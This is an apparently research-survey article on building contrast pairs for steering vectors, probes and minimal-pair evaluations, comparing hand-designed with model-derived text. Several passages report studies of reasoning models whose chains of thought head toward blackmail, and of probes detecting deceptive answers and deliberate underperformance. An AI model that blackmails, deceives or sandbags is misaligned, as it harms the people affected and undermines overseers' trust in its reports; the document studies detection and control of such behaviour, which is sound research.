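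A large distance between the positive and negative averages does not guarantee good steering. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that, across 50 behaviours, this distance explained only 0.2% of the variation in steering quality. This can be consistent with Braun because the two measures can differ. The averages can be far apart while the individual texts are scattered so widely that the two groups overlap, or close together with hardly any scatter. Researchers should therefore check how well the pairs agree and how much the groups overlap, not only the distance between the averages.

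Good agreement among the training pairs is weak evidence of how a vector will affect a prompt on which the model has a different preference. Yu and colleagues built a vector in Gemma-3-4B from correct minus wrong answers and applied it unchanged to other questions. The vector raised the correct answer's log probability more than the wrong one's when the model already preferred the correct answer, but did the opposite when the model preferred the wrong answer. This happened on questions about both social bias and safety. A test set consisting mostly of questions the model already answers correctly would hide the reversal, so held-out cases should include enough questions on which the model's first choice is wrong.

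## Tests and trade-offs of hand-designed and model-derived pairs

Pairs can come from a template, another model or the model under study, and it is not obvious how much the choice matters. Few experiments compare these options directly. The clearest comparison is fairly old and comes from machine translation.

### Predicting what a translation system writes

In *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, Vamvas and Sennrich (2021) tested whether English-to-German translation systems make an error about as often as they prefer the wrong sentence in minimal pairs. If so, a system that prefers the wrong sentence in 5% of pairs would make that error about 5% of the time.

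They chose two errors that such systems hardly ever make. One replaces a noun with "Ding" ("thing"), and the other uses the genitive after a preposition that requires the dative, as in "seit des Tags" instead of "seit dem Tag". Because both errors are very rare in real translations, a noticeable error rate on the pairs is a false positive. For comparison, they tested two errors that systems are known to make: dropping the negative prefix "un-" and leaving out a clause.

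Each pair consisted of a German translation and an edited copy with the error. In one version of the test, the translations came from people. In the other, they came from four commercial translation programs. The score of a translation was its average log probability per token. Vamvas and Sennrich tested a large system with 270 million parameters and a small one with 51 million, which had learned from the large system's translations. The table gives the share of pairs in which each system preferred the wrong version:

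| Error | Large system, human text | Large system, machine text | Small system, human text | Small system, machine text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ding" for a noun | 0.9% | 0.1% | 5.3% | 1.3% |
| Wrong genitive | 4.6% | 0.1% | 8.8% | 0.4% |
| Missing "un-" | 6.0% | 3.3% | 21.7% | 6.1% |
| Missing clause | 24.5% | 12.3% | 28.7% | 13.7% |

Going by the human-written pairs, the small system would use the wrong genitive about once in eleven opportunities. The estimate from the machine-written pairs is once in 250. A stronger system also did worse on the human-written pairs, preferring the wrong genitive in 5.8% of them and in none of the machine-written ones.

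One of their examples shows how a false positive arises. The English sentence says that a committee wanted to vote on an appointment. The small system's own translation scores −0.09, or a typical probability of 0.91 per token. The human translation uses less common words for "committee" and "appointment" and scores −3.61, or about 0.03 per token. Replacing its unusual word for "appointment" with "Ding" raises the score to −2.34, so the test counts the system as preferring the error, although the system would write neither sentence. The machine-written translation is identical to the system's own, and inserting "Ding" lowers its score to −1.25.

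Vamvas and Sennrich measure this problem as the gap between the score of the system's own translation and that of the higher-scoring side of the pair. For the small system, the average gap was between 2.5 and 2.8 with human text and between 0.7 and 1.1 with machine text. The machine text came from commercial programs rather than the systems under test, so the gap did not reach zero and the pairs are, strictly speaking, machine-written rather than model-derived.

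The machine-written tests also lost many cases. The genitive test shrank from 3,404 pairs to 635. In one sentence, the human translator used "mitsamt" ("along with"), which requires the dative, but the machine translation used "und" ("and"), which left nothing to edit. Vamvas and Sennrich also dropped translations they could not check automatically against the human version. The remaining sentences may have been easier, which would explain some of the improvement. But the "Ding" test stayed about the same size, with 18,647 human-written pairs and 18,659 machine-written ones, and the small system's error rate still fell from 5.3% to 1.3%.

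The results for the two realistic errors are harder to interpret because, without a count of how often the systems leave out clauses when they translate freely, it is unclear whether 24.5% or 12.3% is closer to the true rate. The experiment shows that human-written pairs can suggest errors a system does not make, but not that machine-written pairs give the right rate for errors it does make. It is also uncertain how well the result applies to conversation, where a question has many more acceptable answers than a sentence has translations.

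Vamvas and Sennrich still recommend human-written pairs for testing how a system handles unlikely text. For example, a translator may insist on a particular term, and the system has to continue from words it would not have generated.

### Handwritten and resampled sentences

In a more recent comparison, Macar and colleagues took reasoning models' chains of thought that were heading towards blackmail or whistleblowing and inserted a sentence that might change the model's course, such as one expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern. They wrote some of these sentences by hand and took others from another model or from the same model's reasoning in a different context. They also resampled from the model at the chosen position and kept new sentences with the intended meaning. They call only these resampled sentences on-policy, because the model could plausibly have written them at that point.

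The first three kinds of sentence hardly changed how often the model went on to blackmail or whistleblow. The resampled sentences had much larger effects, and for some targets the rate fell by 100%. Sentences from the same model's other reasoning did no better than handwritten ones, so the effect probably depends on how well a sentence fits the text before it, not on which model wrote it.

Macar and colleagues also classified what happened immediately after each insertion, and repeated this test on mathematics problems. The remaining cases are ones where the model acknowledged the sentence but kept its plan:

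| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Mathematics: no effect | Mathematics: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, resampled sentences changed the immediate plan only slightly more often than handwritten ones, even though the final outcomes differed greatly. In mathematics, the model ignored resampled sentences most often and handwritten ones least often. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on context than an objection to a strategy does.

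The resampled sentences were also more specific than the handwritten ones. A typical handwritten sentence was "Actually, I'm not sure about this." One resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative", responded to the model's idea that a particular person might have a passcode. Some of the resampled sentences' advantage could come from addressing the right idea, and a researcher could test this by writing equally specific sentences by hand. Handwritten sentences of doubt can be inserted anywhere, but resampling only produces them where the model already had some tendency to doubt.

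On-policy text made a smaller difference in a third setting. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) concerns a tool that learns to read information from a model's activations, partly by predicting the tokens before or after them. Training it on the model's own chains of thought instead of web text raised its score from 0.244 to 0.274, averaged over three training runs.

### When the subject changes

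Pairs in the model's own words do not guarantee that a probe will work on a new kind of example. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on three sets of honest and deceptive responses. In the first, a system prompt told the model to answer factual questions truthfully or falsely. The second consisted of role-play that called for deception, and the third of answers that contradicted what the model seemed to believe. The table gives the AUROC for Gemma 3 27B, where 0.5 is chance:

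| Training set | Tested on factual answers | Tested on role-play | Tested on contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Each probe was almost perfect on its own kind of deception. But on the third set, the probe from the factual questions usually ranked honest responses above deceptive ones. Kumar read the activations at the end of generated responses, so on-policy text did not prevent the failure. The experiment did not test human-written responses, which might have done even worse.

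A check on the factual questions suggests one cause. In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model had answered correctly despite the instruction to lie. For Gemma 3 4B, the probe's AUROC was 0.998 when the model had lied and 0.999 when it had not. The probe therefore detected the instruction, or a state that followed from it, whether or not the answer was false.

More varied training pairs helped probes handle changes of style. Probes trained on plain responses fell to chance when Gemma 3 27B answered in styles such as a pirate's or a poet's. Kumar then added four styles to the training data and tested the new probes on four other styles, where their average AUROC was 0.983. Researchers can vary both hand-designed and model-derived pairs in this way, and doing so may help more than changing who writes them.

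### What hand design makes possible

With hand-designed pairs, a researcher can state in advance which word should matter and then check whether it does. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (Prins, Punzo and colleagues, 2026) did this with four open models of three to seven billion parameters. One prompt labels "Katherine can't help herself" as grammatical and "Katherine can't help himself" as ungrammatical. A second prompt swaps the two sentences, which makes the labels wrong. The model passes if it assigns a higher overall probability to the correctly labelled prompt.

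Prins and colleagues also measured where the difference arises by comparing each token's perplexity, which is one divided by its probability, between the two prompts. If the model relies on the grammar, most of the difference should occur at "herself" and "himself", which they call pivotal tokens. The share of the difference at the pivotal tokens did not correlate with accuracy across the tasks, so a model can pass the test without showing the expected pattern. On a task about stereotypes, for instance, part of the difference occurred at the full stop after the sentence.

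A pair built from the model's own alternatives could also show an effect at the full stop, but a researcher with no prior expectation would have no reason to find it surprising.

The abstract states that pivotal tokens never fully explain the difference, but the results include a task about ambiguous sentences on which they sometimes did. On the grammar, animacy and stereotype tasks, they explained at most about 50% by a second measure. That limit may come from the formula:

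normalised share = average share of the pivotal tokens − median share of all tokens

Suppose "herself" accounts for 60% of the difference and "himself" for the other 40%. Together they account for all of it, but their average share is only 50%. A control task with nonsense words and one real word had a similar ceiling of about 50% to 60%, even though its pivotal tokens should have explained the whole difference. The first measure avoids this problem by adding the shares, so the lack of correlation with accuracy is better evidence than the 50% limit.

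Perplexity also gives improbable tokens a large influence. Halving a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.25 raises its perplexity by 2, while halving it from 0.001 to 0.0005 raises its perplexity by 1,000. Prins and colleagues chose perplexity because they wanted to capture these spikes at wrong words. A researcher interested in likely choices would do better with log probabilities.

Hand-designed pairs also make it possible to give many models the same test. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad benchmark, adopted BLiMP's fixed sentence pairs for this purpose. However, the same words are not equally familiar to every model. *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (2026) compares models trained on different collections of text, including speech to children. It describes solving this problem by giving each collection its own test sentences, with words from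 comparable frequency ranges. This makes the test fairer, but the models are no longer tested on identical pairs.

Hand design can also produce behaviour that a model rarely shows. Sampling ordinary answers from a mostly honest model would yield few lies. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes pairs built from 306 true facts. In each pair, one system prompt describes the assistant as honest and the other describes it as deceptive. Both prompts are followed by the same true statement without its last five words, so the model could still finish it truthfully or falsely. The probe uses only this statement's tokens, because the system prompt would reveal the label.

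Even if the system prompt's tokens are left out, attention can carry information about the word "deceptive" forward to the statement, so the probe may again learn to detect the instruction instead of an intention to deceive. Models also do not always follow such instructions. Kumar planned a fourth set in which models would deliberately perform badly, but abandoned it because they seldom complied.

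### Which cases model-derived pairs leave out

Researchers can build model-derived pairs without a prior idea of what a model gets wrong. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) used the scores of older models to build sentence pairs on which two models disagreed. In one pair, GPT-2's log probability was 24.47 higher for one sentence, while RoBERTa's was 30.89 higher for the other. All ten people who judged the pair agreed with RoBERTa. Such pairs reveal weaknesses that a grammar template might miss, but they don't show how common those weaknesses are, because the search looks for extreme disagreements.

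Searches based on sampling have a different bias. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 questions, of which 100 are close calls that the model answers "yes" half the time. On the other 900, it gives one answer 99% of the time. The researcher samples ten responses to each question and keeps the questions that produced both answers. The chance of keeping a question with probability p of "yes" is

1 − p¹⁰ − (1 − p)¹⁰

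The chance of being kept is 0.998 for a close call and 0.096 for each of the other questions. About 100 close calls and 86 other questions remain, so the share of close calls rises from 10% to 54%. A researcher can correct for this by weighting each remaining question by one divided by its chance of being kept. The correction cannot recover questions that the model always answers the same way.

Macar and colleagues disclosed this kind of selection in their study of how a model screens job applicants. They ran each prompt 100 times and chose eight whose answers varied. The model said "yes" to these 46.3% of the time on average. The statements that swayed the model in these cases may have little effect when it almost always rejects the candidate. Their finding that a misleading hint's influence builds up gradually has a similar limit. Such hints usually fail to change the answer, but the finding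 comes only from questions where the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by at least ten percentage points.

Selection can also favour pairs in which the model strongly prefers one continuation. Tan and colleagues required a minimum logit difference, which excludes near ties, and most of the failures they examined yielded no clean pair. Their results therefore cover a different part of a model's behaviour from those of a search for near ties, even if both use the model's own alternatives.

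The search requires much more computation than a hand-designed test. A model can score BLiMP's 67,000 pairs in 134,000 runs, one for each sentence. In the earlier example, a full search through a single 200-token answer needs about three million runs, one for each generated token. Macar and colleagues name the amount of computation as the main limitation of their approach and consider it better suited to offline analysis than to monitoring a model in use. Hand-designed pairs take more of the researchers' time, though much less once a template exists.

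### Comparing one model with another

Pairs from one model's failures put that model at a disadvantage in any comparison, such as one with the larger models and later checkpoints that Tan and colleagues tested. Suppose models A and B each fail on 100 of 1,000 questions, and 40 of them are the same. On the questions A got wrong, A scores zero and B scores 60%. On the questions B got wrong, the scores are reversed. Either set alone makes one model look far better, although the two are equally accurate. A researcher using model-derived pairs should collect them from both models, test each model on both sets and report all four scores.

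Testing a second model can also show whether pairs suit only one model or are good in general. *Genesis Steering* (2026) reports steering vectors made from seven sets of refusals and compliant answers, with 128 examples of each kind per set. Three of the sets had been part of the training data of Tülu-3-8B, the model under study. Vectors from these three sets scored between 0.924 and 0.990 on Tülu, compared with 0.730 to 0.977 for the other four. But the three sets also produced strong vectors for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which served as a control. The advantage may therefore come from the quality of the examples rather than from Tülu's training on them.

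### Combining a hypothesis with the model's own alternatives

Researchers can state a hypothesis and still use words that the model finds likely. Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021), in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, did this for agreement between subject and verb. In "The senators that the skater ___ are young", the missing verb has to be singular. The usual test tried "like", "hate" and "love". BERT gave "like" a higher probability than "likes", so it scored only 0.67. Its own likeliest verbs were different:

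| Verb | Probability of the correct form | Probability of the wrong form |
|---|---|---|
| meet | 0.20 | 0.048 |
| encounter | 0.057 | 0.023 |
| see | 0.057 | 0.019 |

BERT prefers the correct form of all three. The table also shows why the most likely alternative is not always the best foil. The words ranked just below "meets" are "encounters" and "sees", which change the meaning but not the grammar. "Meet" is slightly less likely, but it differs from "meets" only in agreement.

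Newman and colleagues used two scores to answer two different questions. The first gives every verb on a long list the same weight and counts how often the correct form is more likely. It tests whether the model can apply the rule to any verb. The second estimates how often the model would write a correct form:

score = Σ p(correct form) / Σ ( p(correct form) + p(wrong form) )

with both sums over all verbs on the list. For the three verbs in the table, it is 0.314/0.404, or 0.78. The two scores can differ considerably. For verbs inside a reported statement, as in "the judges said that the pilot smiles", GPT2-XL scored 0.89 with the few hand-picked verbs, 0.65 with equal weights and 0.96 with the model's own weights. The hand-picked verbs thus overstated how well the model applies the rule in general. The last figure is a probability and the other two count pairs, so they are only roughly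 comparable, but it suggests that GPT2-XL would rarely write the wrong form.

This design still makes models hard to compare. Newman and colleagues started with 3,562 verbs but used only those with both forms in a model's vocabulary, which left 980 for one version of BERT and 1,265 for GPT2-XL. Using only verbs that all the models share would help, although each model would still weight them differently.

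A mixed design can also leave the model's answer out of the pair. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) describes prompts that share a question, stop before the answer, and differ only in whether they tell the model that it is honest or dishonest. Asked for the capital of France, the model would continue one prompt with "Paris" and the other with "Berlin", but neither word enters the training data, so the difference between them cannot confound the result. The researcher defines the contrast, and the difference in the model's behaviour determines the steering direction, without anyone labelling the answers. The prompts still name the quality under study, so they carry the same risk as the instructions in Kumar's experiment.

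*AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o to write contrast pairs and the studied model to help filter them. To steer a model from "treasury" to "bank", it uses prompts that ask the model to guess a word from clues. The clues "money, finance, teller, account" suggest "bank", and "money, finance, bonds, reserve" suggest "treasury". GPT-4o writes 500 pairs of such lists for each pair of words. Because positive and negative prompts often differ in several ways at once, a filter removes pairs whose lists differ in length by more than two tokens, along with clues that give away the answer. The program also discards pairs if a simple classifier cannot use the studied model's activations to distinguish the two kinds of list. About 130 of the 500 pairs remain.

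With Llama-3.1-8B, a judge scored the resulting vectors from 0 to 2. They averaged 1.28 on sentences that already suggested the target word, such as one about depositing a paycheck, and 0.66 on sentences that suggested the original word, where steering has more to change. The filter also favours contrasts that the model already represents clearly. Abstract targets such as "ambiguity" and "luck" generally passed it less easily than concrete ones, so results for the surviving pairs may overstate how well the method works on abstract words.
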